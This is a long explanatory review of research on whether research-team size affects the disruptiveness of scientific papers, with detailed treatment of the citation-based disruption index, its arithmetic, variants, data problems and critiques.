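# Team size and the disruptiveness of scientific work

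## Why the size of research teams became a question

Researchers in the science of science, who use publication records to study how research happens, have long asked whether the number of people on a project affects the kind of result it produces. Much of the recent argument concerns disruptiveness, meaning whether later authors cite a work instead of its predecessors or alongside them. Funders have a practical interest in the answer because the way they divide their money influences the size of research teams.

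A funder with a large sum can build one big organisation or pay for many small groups working on different things. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation from a sociological perspective, told The Conversation that this choice is the subject of a "long, long debate". Funders of AI safety, the research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, face the same choice.

People who favour small groups often cite studies of team size. James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist and co-author of the best-known of these studies, told Physics World that funding agencies should take on more of the risk of failure that comes with small teams. Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* turned the same research into general advice. LMU Munich's notice *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2026) says that if the finding holds,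 funders might conclude that small groups deserve special support. In their paper, Evans and his co-authors more cautiously recommended supporting both small and large teams.

Interest in team size grew largely out of two claims. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in 2019 that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology, while large teams tend to develop what already exists. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents have become less disruptive over time. Both groups used the same citation-based measure of disruption.

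### How far teams have grown

*Team size matters* (Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2014) covers 32.5 million papers published from 1900 to 2011. Over those years, the share of papers with a single author fell from 87% to 7% in the natural and medical sciences, and from 97% to 38% in the social sciences and humanities. Two-author papers replaced them at first, but in the natural and medical sciences the share of two-author papers began to fall in the early 1960s, and the share of three-author papers in the early 1980s. By 2011, more than half of the papers in those sciences had four to ten authors.

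*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) gives more recent counts, based on about 47 million papers published before 2020. The shares below are calculated from its totals.

| Decade | One author | Two authors | Three to nine | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 49% | 31% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1970s | 32% | 34% | 34% | 0.3% |
| 1990s | 20% | 25% | 53% | 1.8% |
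| 2010s | 13% | 18% | 63% | 6.1% |

The share of papers with one or two authors fell from 80% to 31%. The true share of solo work is probably higher than the table shows, because Huang and Xie kept only papers with five or more references and at least one citation. Before they applied the citation filter, 39% of the solo papers in their data had no citations, compared with 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors.

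Team size differs a lot between fields. In astronomy the average paper had close to one author until 1960 and about ten in 2025, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026). Computer science moved from 2.6 authors per paper in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024, according to *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025). Huge teams attract attention but remain rare. Across the six fields that *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) covers, teams of more than 20 people wrote 0.97% of the papers in 2023–2025, up from 0.41% in 2010–2014. The Institute for Scientific Information, in a report cited here as ISI (2020), found that three was the most common number of authors and that 95% of papers had ten or fewer. So most of the evidence on team size compares, say, two people with eight, and much less of it compares two with a thousand.

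Large teams also get cited more. Larivière and colleagues adjusted for field and year and excluded self-citations, and still found that citation rates in the natural and medical sciences rose with the number of authors up to about 45, then levelled off. A paper now needs a larger team than it once did to gain the same citation advantage. Rull concedes in *Does solo publication still make sense?*, an essay defending solo work, that teams have produced virtually all of the exceptionally high-impact papers since the start of this century. Researchers wanted a separate measure of disruption because citation counts show how much later authors used a paper, and a paper can be very useful without displacing earlier work.

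The long decline in solo authorship has recently paused, and in places reversed. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) analysed more than 300 million works and found that the decline halted around late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In most fields, the average number of authors also stopped rising or began to fall. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) studied arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals publish them. Solo papers fell from 20.6% of arXiv submissions in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026.

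Both authors suspect that AI tools now do work that once required a co-author. Matsui's results by field fit that idea, since chemistry and physics, which depend on laboratories and instruments, show no rebound. This evidence is correlational, however, and Alsudais did not test the cause. Solo papers remain a small minority of scientific output.

### What an author list measures

In nearly all of this research, "team size" means the number of names on the paper. Analysts use that number because it is available for tens of millions of papers, while almost no other information about the teams is. Some analysts word this more carefully. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026), for example, uses "publication team" because an author list may leave out people who worked on the project.

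A paper's author list often leaves out people who contributed to the work. Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues (2016), in *The sum of it all*, describe an interview study in which Grit Laudel examined the work behind 133 publications. About a third of the contributions were credited only in the acknowledgements, and about half received no public credit. In economics, graduate students who collect and clean the data commonly get a footnote (*A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science*, 2014), and a solo economist can draw on several assistants (*AI and the research assistant*, 2026). A language model that takes over a co-author's share of the work does not appear in the author list either.

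Author lists can also be too long. *Authorship ethics* (2021), a research review, distinguishes gift authorship, given as a favour to someone who does not qualify, from guest or honorary authorship, which adds a senior person out of courtesy or for prestige. Medical journals have had formal rules since 1988. The current version requires authors to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final text and accept responsibility for it. In one study in the review, only 49% of authors who claimed to meet such criteria met them.

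Author counts can overstate or understate team size when the work is done by a consortium, in which many institutions share one project. Large particle-physics projects keep a standard list of members and attach the whole list to each paper, so one article in 2015 had more than 5,000 authors. Clarivate (2019), the company that owns the Web of Science database, recommended excluding papers with more than 100 authors from national and institutional comparisons because they distort the results. In other cases, a whole collaboration may be listed as one name. Alsudais found that between 1.3% and 2.7% of apparently solo papers, depending on the year, were the work of a group.

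Paul-Hus and colleagues counted the people thanked in about a million papers from 2015. The average physics paper had 10.7 authors and thanked about one person, while the average social science paper had 2.7 authors and thanked 2.8 people. When the people thanked were counted along with the authors, the relative spread in average team size across disciplines fell from 43% to 31%. The sample included only papers that acknowledged funding, so it doesn't represent all research.

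Most analysts try to compare papers within a field, but this solves only part of the problem. In ten of the twelve disciplines in the same study, solo authors thanked more people on average than teams of any size did. So even within one field, author counts probably exaggerate the difference between working alone and working in a team.

An author list also does not show the size of the organisation behind it. Three people at an institute with two thousand staff and three people in a rented office both count as a team of three.

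### Citation networks and the databases behind them

A citation network maps which papers cite which. Each paper is a point, and each entry in its reference list is an arrow to an earlier work. A paper's outgoing arrows are fixed at publication, but the incoming ones, its citations, can keep arriving for decades, so an analyst has to decide how many years of them to count (the citation window). A plain citation count uses only the number of incoming arrows. Researchers who study disruption also check whether the papers that cite a work still cite the sources it drew on.

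To draw such a map a researcher needs a database, and the choice of database affects the answer. Four names come up repeatedly:

- **Web of Science** is Clarivate's commercial index, with records that reach back to 1900. Rull notes that it covers the natural and medical sciences well and the social sciences and humanities less fully.
- **Scopus** is a rival commercial index from the publisher Elsevier.
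- **OpenAlex** is a free database with far broader contents, including books, dissertations and datasets. Of the 300 million works that Matsui took from it, 126 million counted as peer-reviewed papers.
- **SciSciNet** is a dataset for research on science itself. Its second version attaches ready-made disruption scores to OpenAlex papers, and Huang and Xie point out that its creators overlap with the team behind the 2019 study.

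OpenAlex is broad, but it has no complete marker for peer review, so Matsui had to infer it from the type of publication and where it appeared. He also had to remove a journal on butterflies and moths that appeared in the database as its largest peer-reviewed source in 2023–24, with papers in all 26 fields of science.

Estimates of the share of papers with a single author vary widely between sources. For 2017, Times Higher Education reported 10.8% in Scopus, while Alsudais reported 18.0% on arXiv and 33.7% among articles in OpenAlex. These databases cover different fields and kinds of document, so their figures should differ, but a threefold gap is large. Following a trend within one database is much safer than comparing levels between two.

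Gaps in the reference lists are a more specific danger. A paper whose references are missing from the database appears to have no predecessors, which can give it a falsely high disruption score.

### What author fixed effects can and cannot remove

People who work alone may differ from people who work in large teams in ways that have nothing to do with team size. A researcher with contrarian tastes might avoid collaborators and also write disruptive papers. Author fixed effects are a standard way to deal with this. The analyst gives each person a baseline of their own, then asks whether that person's papers score above or below it as the team gets bigger:

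score of a paper = author's baseline + *b* × team size + everything else

The quantity of interest is *b*. Suppose one researcher usually works alone and her papers average 0.10 on some scale, while another usually works in groups of eight and his papers average 0.00. Suppose also that each researcher's average is the same whatever the size of the team. Small teams will still score higher when the papers are pooled. Giving each researcher a separate baseline makes the estimate of *b* zero, which is correct because team size doesn't affect either researcher's scores.

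Comparing papers by the same researcher removes the influence of anything constant about that person, such as training, temperament or lasting ability, but not of things that change from one paper to the next. People choose collaborators to suit the project. Someone might write up an odd idea alone and recruit ten colleagues for an expensive experiment, in which case the kind of project could explain the disruptiveness scores better than the number of people. Career stage and funding also change, although an analyst can adjust for them where the data exist. A researcher who always works in groups of three contributes nothing to the estimated relationship between team size and disruptiveness, because their team size never varies.

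Matsui's results for engineering show why it helps to separate changes in individual behavior from changes in the mix of authors. Engineering had the largest upward break in the solo share of any field after 2022, but when he adjusted for the changing mix, an individual engineer's probability of publishing alone had barely moved. The rise came mostly from changes in who was publishing and where.

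Even a careful analysis has two weaknesses. OpenAlex assigns papers to people by algorithm, so two researchers with the same name can end up sharing one baseline. More seriously, the score may fall automatically as reference lists get longer. If it does, a researcher who cites more works when writing with a large team will get lower scores for those papers, even if the work is no less disruptive. With author fixed effects, that drop would still look like an effect of team size.

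## The disruption index: how it is computed and what it captures

The 2019 claim about small teams and the 2023 claim about declining disruptiveness both rest on one score, the disruption index (D). Funk and Owen-Smith designed it for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017). They wanted to distinguish between inventions that draw attention away from earlier technology and inventions that make it more valuable, which a plain citation count cannot do. According to *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023), Wu, Wang and Evans were the first to apply the index to scientific papers, in their 2019 study of team size.

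### Computing the score

The calculation starts from one focal paper and its reference list. An analyst collects every later paper that cites the focal paper, any of its references, or both, and counts them in three groups:

- **N_F** is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- **N_B** is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
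- **N_R** is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The index is then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

The numerator is positive when more papers cite the focal paper without its references than with them. The denominator counts all the later papers, including those in N_R, which don't cite the focal paper. N_R can't change the sign of the score, but a large N_R brings the score closer to zero.

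*A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) explains that a paper's disruption index is at its maximum of 1 when every later paper either cites it but none of its references, or cites neither it nor its references. The index is at its minimum of −1 when every later paper in the count cites both the paper and at least one of its references.

James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a disruption index of 0.62, based on citations from its first five years. Later authors cited it without also citing the models it replaced, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper has an index of −0.22 over the same period. Kohn and Sham used established theorems to develop a method for calculating electronic structure, and later authors kept citing earlier work along with their paper. Both papers reported Nobel-winning work and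 received more than a hundred citations within five years.

Scores this far from zero are rare. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) computed D for 42 million journal articles. They found that 62% scored zero or below and that the median was about −0.0001.

### A worked example

A hypothetical paper has a short reference list. Over the years, 60 papers cite it but none of its references, 20 cite it and at least one of its references, and 120 cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Its disruption index, D, is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 120) = 40/200 = 0.20, which would be very high for a real paper.

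Now suppose the focal paper had also cited a famous paper in its field, with nothing else changed. Of the 60 papers that cited the focal paper alone, 15 also cite the famous paper, so they move from N_F to N_B. Another 400 papers cite the famous paper but neither the focal paper nor its other references, so they are added to N_R. N_F, N_B and N_R are now 45, 35 and 520, and D falls to 10/600, or about 0.02. The focal paper's score has dropped by more than 90%, although its findings are the same and the same 80 papers cite it.

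If the entire reference list is missing, D rises to its maximum of 1. There are no references for later papers to cite, so all 80 citing papers count toward N_F. This gives N_F = 80, N_B = N_R = 0, and D = 80/80 = 1. The score would be the same if the paper had only one citation.

Something close to the famous-reference case happens with real papers. Leibel and Bornmann describe an experiment in which Liu, Zhang and Li deleted items from the reference list of a 2015 paper about "sleeping beauties", which are papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then attract many citations. The 2015 paper originally scored −0.541 within a set of 165 papers on the subject. Deleting only the highly cited 2004 paper that named the phenomenon raised the score to −0.176, while deleting less-cited references made little or no difference. Researchers could therefore improve a paper's score by leaving out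 its most important source.

Gaps in a database's records also raise scores. The Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index generally omits citations to English-language publications, and Leibel and Bornmann report that 27.5% of the papers sampled from it scored exactly 1. The share was 3.1% for management papers in Web of Science and below 2% for four other fields. Records that list no references because of such gaps are also central to the dispute over whether science has become less disruptive. Many analysts now score only papers with at least ten references and ten citations, which removes the worst cases.

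### Citation inflation

Reference lists have grown for decades. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*. The number of papers has also grown, so total citations in Web of Science have doubled about every 13.6 years. Petersen and his co-authors argue that this citation inflation pushes D toward zero even if the content of science stays the same.

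Their argument starts by rewriting the formula:

D = [(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B)] ÷ [1 + N_R / (N_F + N_B)]

The first bracket depends only on the papers that cite the focal paper and always lies between −1 and 1, while the second has no upper limit. In the worked example, the first bracket is 40/80, or 0.50, and the second is 1 + 120/80, or 2.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.20 again. After the authors add the famous reference, the first bracket falls to 0.125 and the second rises to 7.5.

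Petersen and his co-authors reason that N_R grows with both the number of papers published and the average length of reference lists, while the number of papers citing a focal paper grows only with the number published. The second bracket therefore rises as reference lists get longer, and D shrinks.

They tested this on artificial citation networks, in which papers have no content and so cannot become less innovative. Ten networks grew for 150 periods at realistic rates, ending with 73 references per paper. Another ten were statistically identical for 107 periods, after which the researchers held reference lists at 34. In the first set, average D fell by about as much as the 2023 study had reported for real papers. In the second, the decline reversed as soon as reference lists stopped growing. Longer lists alone can therefore produce a decline as large as the reported one, but the simulation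 doesn't show how much of the decline in real data they cause.

For evidence from real papers, Petersen and colleagues compared 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which in 2011 began to offer authors a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. The online-only articles averaged 57 references and the ordinary ones 41, but the two groups were nearly identical in citations and team size. The longer articles had disruption scores slightly closer to zero, and in the researchers' model the difference in reference count accounted for the whole gap. Authors chose the format themselves, so this is not quite an experiment, but the comparison is good because the journal reviewed both kinds of article in the same way.

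The PNAS test used the absolute value of D. Most papers score slightly below zero, so a pull toward zero raises their scores. This probably helps explain a result in Leibel and Bornmann's review, which covers papers from five fields in Web of Science. Among papers with fewer than ten references, those with more references had lower scores. Above ten, the relationship was positive, although it was negligible in management and engineering. More references therefore don't always mean a lower D. Still, papers with more authors tend to have longer reference lists, so comparing small teams with large ones also means comparing short lists with long ones.

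Lin and colleagues, whose group includes Lingfei Wu of the 2019 study, reply that the length of the list isn't the real obstacle. In a random sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference received on average 40% of all the citations that went to the paper's references. N_R therefore depends mainly on that one work. They simplify the formula to

D ≈ d / (1 + b)

where d is the first bracket in the equation above and b is the number of citations to the most-cited reference divided by the number of citations to the focal paper. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median value of b was 119, which explains why most scores are so close to zero. When they compared papers with similar values of d and b, D no longer depended on the length of the reference list.

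This is less conclusive than it seems, because a longer reference list is more likely to include a very famous paper, and holding b fixed therefore removes one of the main ways in which length affects the score. Petersen and his co-authors also point out that one highly cited reference is enough to drive D to zero, so the two groups agree about the arithmetic but disagree about what it means. Lin and other defenders of the index see a famous predecessor as a real burden that a new idea has to overcome. The critics argue that the penalty depends on citing habits that have changed over time and have little to do with innovation.

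Lin and her co-authors recommend comparing collections of papers by the sign of D instead of its average, because the sign depends less on the length of the reference list. In the worked example, adding the extra reference doesn't change the sign. It would have if 21 of the 60 papers, instead of 15, had also cited the famous work.

### Other versions of the index

N_R can also move the index in the wrong direction. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of a paper that 10 later papers cite alone and 90 cite together with its references. D is −0.80 if N_R is zero and rises to −0.40 if N_R is 100. Heavier citation of the references thus makes this developmental paper look less developmental, even though it is supposed to count as evidence against disruption.

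One response is to drop N_R, which leaves the first bracket in Petersen's equation. Another is DI5, which keeps N_R but counts a paper in N_B only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references. This threshold is arbitrary, but it is meant to exclude papers that cite one or two classics out of habit and keep those that rely heavily on the same sources. The table shows each version applied to the worked example, also assuming that 4 of the 20 papers in N_B cite at least five of the focal paper's references and that the famous reference doesn't change this.

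| Version | Original list | Famous reference added | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Without N_R | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1 |
| DI5 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1 |

Both alternatives reduce the distortion from one famous reference but don't remove it, and neither helps when the references are missing. Lin and her co-authors think the version without N_R is better for telling ordinary papers apart and the original is better for finding the rare paper that outgrows its predecessors.

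They also argue that the variants behave alike, and quote a 2020 study by Bornmann and three co-authors in support. Leibel and Bornmann's account of that study suggests otherwise. The study applied factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, to 157,020 biomedical papers. DI5 formed one group with the version without N_R and two other variants. The original D had only a weak link to that group (0.24, compared with 0.90 for DI5) and a stronger, negative link to citation counts (−0.69). A result for one version may therefore not hold for another.

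Other researchers have questioned whether a single number can capture disruptiveness. Digital photography, for example, built on electrical technology but undermined chemical photography, so Chen, Shao and Fan proposed separate scores for disruption and consolidation. They calculate both scores against each predecessor and then average the results.

A more radical replacement drops the three counts. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a method that gives each paper two positions in a map of the whole citation network, one for the research it builds on and one for the research it inspires. The method's developers say the usual index is unreliable for simultaneous discoveries. If one discoverer cites the other, later authors who credit both add to N_B, which makes the work look developmental.

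### The citation window

The choice of citation window affects every version of the index. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.62 with a five-year window. Lin and her co-authors report 0.96 for the same paper, a figure from the 2019 study, which used the longest window available.

Researchers disagree about how long to wait before computing a paper's disruption index. Bornmann and Tekles followed the scores of four well-known papers and recommended waiting at least three years, but one score took five years to settle and two had still not fully settled after fifteen. Lin and her co-authors say ten years or more may be necessary, especially for disruptive papers, which tend to gain recognition slowly. But a long window excludes recent work. A study with a ten-year window can't score a paper from 2020 until 2030.

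### Novelty, impact and importance

People often use "disruptive" as a synonym for original, influential or important. The index measures none of these directly.

Novelty concerns where a paper's ideas come from. Analysts usually estimate it from unusual combinations in the reference list, so they can score a paper on the day it appears. D also depends on what later authors do, so a paper that combines ideas in a new way but attracts no citations is novel without being disruptive. Among cited papers, the relationship between novelty and disruption is unclear. Leahey, Lee and Funk found that in a set of highly cited classics, new methods were associated with higher disruption scores and new theories with lower ones. Shibayama and Wang, who surveyed life scientists in Japan and used their own variant of the index, found a positive association with theoretical originality and none with new methods.

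To show how disruption differs from citation impact (the plain citation count), supporters of the index often compare Watson and Crick's paper with the 2001 paper that reported the first sequence of the human genome. The two have similarly high citation counts, but the DNA paper scores 0.96 and the genome paper scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%. The contrast makes intuitive sense, since the genome project built on the discovery of DNA's structure. But Petersen and colleagues object that Watson and Crick cited 6 earlier works, while the genome paper cited 452. The genome paper also had more than 200 authors. We can't tell from this example how much of the gap comes from the kind of contribution and how much from the reference list.

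A 1995 paper by Wolfgang Ketterle's group is the clearest example of an important paper with a low disruption score. The group produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Albert Einstein and Satyendra Nath Bose had predicted decades before, and Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2001. The paper scores −0.58, in the bottom 3% of all papers, because physicists who cite it also cite the earlier work it builds on. The score is accurate as a description of citations, but reading it as a judgement of quality would be a serious mistake.

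Ketterle's paper may be typical of breakthrough papers. Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken (2020) read 335 papers featured in the journal *Science*'s annual "Breakthrough of the Year". They classified each by whether it started from a question or an object of research, whether that question or object was already known, and whether the result agreed with earlier literature. In 77% of cases, the paper answered a known question with a result in line with existing theory. Only 11% went against the literature. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026), in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, argue that papers that go against the literature are the most likely to score as disruptive. If so, a search for high values of D would miss most of what the editors of *Science* regard as breakthroughs.

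### How well the scores match expert judgement

The most favourable test of the index comes from the 2019 study by Wu, Wang and Evans, who asked scholars at leading research institutions in five countries to name papers that had disrupted their field and papers that had developed it. Twenty scholars gave 190 responses. The disruptive papers had an average D of 0.21, in the top 1%, while the developmental papers averaged −0.011. A randomly chosen paper from the disruptive list scores higher than one from the developmental list about 83% of the time.

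That is good agreement, but the task was easy. The researchers gave the scholars a definition and an example of each category and let them choose the clearest cases they could think of, which are much clearer than most papers.

Other tests take a list of outstanding papers and compare their scores with those of ordinary papers. In Leibel and Bornmann's review, the outstanding papers score higher in some of these tests and lower in others.

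| Outstanding papers | Comparison papers | Matched on citations? | D | DI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 877 Nobel papers, 1902–2009 | 3.4 million from the same journals and years | No | Higher (average 0.10) | Not tested |
| 557 Nobel papers, 1900–2016 | 557 from the same journal issues | No | No difference | Not tested |
| 164 Nobel papers, 1964–2000 | 9,034 from the same journal issues | No | Higher by 0.07 | Not tested |
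| 39 milestones in *Physical Review Letters* | About 44,800 from the same journal | No | Higher by 0.15 | Higher by 0.24 |
| 21 milestones in *Physical Review E* | 21,153 from the same journal | No | No clear difference | Higher by 0.08 |
| 268 papers by Nobel and Lasker Award winners | Five biomedical papers for each | Yes | No clear difference | Lower |
| 321 *Science* breakthrough papers | Biomedical papers | Yes | Lower | No clear difference |
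| 2,002 biomedical papers that expert reviewers praised | Biomedical papers | Yes | Lower | Lower |

The outstanding papers scored higher only in tests that did not control for citation counts. In the three tests that matched papers on citations, the advantage vanished or reversed. Famous papers have more citations, which makes it easier for them to outweigh their own references and get a score well away from zero. Some of the index's apparent success may therefore come from citation impact, which Funk and Owen-Smith wanted to get away from. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because one team ran all three matched tests and used mainly biomedical papers. Two of the Nobel tests are also less reliable because they include papers from the early twentieth century, when missing references are common and scores are least reliable.

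Leibel and colleagues instead used researchers' opinions of their own papers. These came from a January 2022 survey by Aksnes, Piro and Fossum, who wrote to 1,250 scientists at Norwegian institutions and received 592 replies. Each respondent rated three of their papers from 2015 to 2018: one highly cited, one moderately cited and one little cited. They scored each paper for importance, originality, solidity and effect on society, and said whether they considered it "groundbreaking", a word that Aksnes and colleagues deliberately left undefined.

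After removing reviews and papers with poor citation records, the researchers had 1,214 papers by 459 authors. They used author fixed effects because some people think more highly of all their own work than others do. They also adjusted for field, year, type of contribution and reference count.

Papers that their authors called groundbreaking had slightly lower disruption scores (D) than the rest, by 0.0026 (p = 0.04), about a quarter of the sample's standard deviation. Their DI5 scores were 0.0016 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then kept only the 416 papers with the best data, those with at least ten citations and at least three-quarters of their references in the database. If poor data had been hiding a real positive connection, it should have appeared in this subset. Instead, the gap in D doubled to −0.0053, and the DI5 difference also became negative,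 though it was not significant.

This result has limitations. The scientists used the word "groundbreaking" generously, applying it to 27% of their papers, and a five-year window is short for work that takes time to displace its predecessors. They also meant something different by the word from what the index measures. A paper rated low on either importance or originality had at most a 5% chance of being called groundbreaking, and neither quality requires later authors to stop citing older work. The test is still a fair check on the common practice of treating D as a measure of major achievement, and D failed it. Leibel and colleagues advise against using either D or DI5 for that purpose when evaluating research.

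### Displacement and merit

Some critics think that better data and better variants can't solve the problem. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) responds to a paper in *Science* on disruption and academic age, but its objection applies to every use of the index. Scientists cite for many reasons, including persuasion and convention. When later authors cite a paper without its references, the only certain change is in whom they cite. Concluding that a new idea has replaced an old one requires an assumption about why people cite, and Larrègue and Gingras say that nobody has justified it.

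A review article can get a high disruption score without overturning anything, because authors often save space by citing the review instead of the studies it summarises.

Larrègue and Gingras also give an example of an article that scores high with only three citations. Two of the citing papers cite none of its references, the third also cites its references, and no other paper cites those references, so D is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. That is higher than the score of John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games, a classic of game theory, which has a D of 0.28 in Lin's data.

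Larrègue and Gingras used the *Science* paper's data to rank countries by the share of articles with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while India had 34.3% and China 26.9%. The ten highest-ranked countries had an average of 2,608 authors each, compared with 40,348 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a shift from international references to local ones. Gaps in database coverage might also contribute, since missing references raise scores.

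This ranking uses only whether a score is above zero, so a paper with one citation counts as much as Watson and Crick's. That makes it weaker evidence against studies that look for extreme scores. But it does weaken the case for relying on the sign of D, which was Lin's remedy for long reference lists. It also shows why a very large sample doesn't remove bias. Averaging over millions of papers cancels random differences in how people cite, but not differences that vary with the groups being compared, whether countries or team sizes.

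Defenders of the index now interpret it more narrowly. In a 2026 paper in *Quantitative Science Studies*, Lin and her co-authors say that D measures displacement, meaning whether a paper has replaced its most-cited reference as an answer to the same question, rather than how innovative the paper is in absolute terms. They suggest that "Displacement Index" might be a more accurate name. On this reading, Ketterle's −0.58 is not evidence against the index, because his group confirmed a theory and displaced nothing. Lower scores for large teams would likewise mean that their papers replace earlier work less often, which leaves open whether those papers are better or worse.

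They still see the index as a way to find breakthroughs, and they recommend it for research evaluation and funding policy. To support the new interpretation, they list celebrated papers next to the references those papers displaced. Watson and Crick's most-cited reference was Pauling and Corey's rival model of DNA. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks (D = 0.53) displaced Stanley Milgram's 1967 study of the same phenomenon. The experts whom Lin and her co-authors interviewed agreed that the 1998 paper was a radical advance.

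The large-scale evidence is less convincing. Lin and colleagues took 49,077 papers with more than 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and found that 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% expected from random pairing. But scientists mostly cite work from their own field whether or not they go on to displace it, so a figure far above 1.4% is unsurprising. A more useful comparison would be with equally cited papers that have low scores. If those papers share a field with their most-cited reference just as often, the 52% is not evidence of displacement.

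## The 2019 finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop

Wu, Wang and Evans published *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* in *Nature* in February 2019. They wanted to know whether larger teams, which get more citations, also do a different kind of work. They predicted that small teams would score higher on the disruption index, and found that they did for scientific papers, patents and software.

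### Papers, patents and software

Descriptions of the study usually mention the 65 million works that the researchers collected. The researchers scored about 26.7 million of them, nearly all papers.

| Type of work | Collected | Scored | Years scored | What counts as a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in Web of Science | 43.7 million | 24.2 million | 1954–2014 | An entry in the reference list |
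| US patents | 4.9 million | 2.5 million | 2002–2014 | An earlier patent that the applicant lists |
| Software projects on GitHub | 16.0 million | 26,900 | 2011–2014 | Copying another project's code |

The researchers analysed only works with at least one citation, which excluded about a third of the papers from 1954 to 2014.

The patent records go back to 1976, but they have distinguished between citations from applicants and citations from patent examiners only since 2001. Wu and colleagues used only the applicants' citations, because examiners tend to cite competing technology instead of the technology that an invention builds on. This is a good reason, but the patent result depends on the choice. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) tried both kinds of citation on patents from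 2009. Disruption fell with team size when they used applicants' citations and rose when they used examiners'.

The software evidence is weaker. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, the researchers counted project A as citing project B if one of A's main contributors copied B's code while working on A. Fewer than 0.2% of the projects they collected entered the resulting citation network, and 69% of those had a D of exactly 1. Because so many projects tie at the maximum, the comparison mostly shows how often teams of different sizes reach it. A summary on the wiki AcaWiki questions whether these data identify disruptive work.

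### The fall from one member to fifty

The researchers converted each D into a percentile, so a paper at the 80th percentile has a higher D than 80% of papers. They then averaged the percentiles for each team size. As teams grew from 1 member to 50, the average fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. In the 2017 preprint, they had incorrectly described these changes in percentile as drops of 70%, 30% and 50%. The *Nature* version describes them correctly.

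Teams of one to ten produced 98% of the papers and 99% of the patents and software projects, so the results for teams as large as fifty rest on a small share of the data. But the decline in disruptiveness was already clear among teams of ordinary size, as Walsh pointed out to The Conversation.

Differences were larger among the most disruptive papers. Of solo papers, 8.6% ranked in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, about six times the 1.4% share for papers by ten authors. But ten-person teams were 50% more likely than average to write a paper in the most-cited 5%.

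A widely repeated figure from this analysis, 72%, is often misreported. Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019) reported that solo authors are 72% more likely to be highly disruptive than teams of five. The 72% comes from comparing the rate for solo authors, 8.6%, with the rate for all papers, 5%. The mistake is understandable, because Wu and colleagues mentioned five-person teams in the same sentence as the 72%.

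### Why a large change in percentile can be a tiny change in D

Most papers have a D very close to zero, so a tiny change in the score can move a paper past millions of others. Wu and colleagues reported both D and its percentile for several groups of papers, which lets readers compare the two scales.

| Papers | Average D | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that name an earlier scientist in the title | −0.0049 | 24th |
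| Review articles | −0.0009 | 46th |
| Boundary between developmental and disruptive | 0 | 70th |
| Original papers that the reviews cite | 0.0008 | 77th |
| Nobel Prize papers | 0.10 | 98th |

D runs from −1 to 1, but the 24th and 77th percentiles differ by only 0.0057. The difference between the 77th and 98th percentiles is about 17 times as large.

The preprint also gives the team-size effect in D. Each additional author was associated with a D 0.00027 lower, so a ten-person team would score about 0.0024 below a solo author. A paper at the 77th percentile that lost 0.0024 would drop below the 46th. The 70-point fall in percentile is also correct, and percentiles are a sensible way to rank such tightly packed scores, but a reader who sees only that figure will probably imagine a much bigger difference between the papers.

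A single citation can greatly change a paper's percentile rank on D. Suppose one later paper cites a focal paper, and 500 others cite at least one of the focal paper's references but not the focal paper itself. If the citing paper cites none of those references, D is 1/501, or about 0.002, which is above the 77th percentile. If it also cites one of them, D is about −0.002, which is below the 46th.

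### An average over mostly little-cited papers

Wu and colleagues' finding that small teams are more disruptive describes an average over millions of papers, most of which had few citations. A paper needed only 24 citations to be in the most-cited quarter. Of the papers scored for disruption, only 26% had a D above zero. Even among single-author papers, more than nine in ten fell outside the most disruptive 5%.

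The average also excludes papers that nobody cited, which were far more common among solo authors than among large teams in Huang and Xie's data. The finding therefore describes only small-team papers that were cited, and someone who starts a solo project has a substantial chance of producing a paper that nobody cites.

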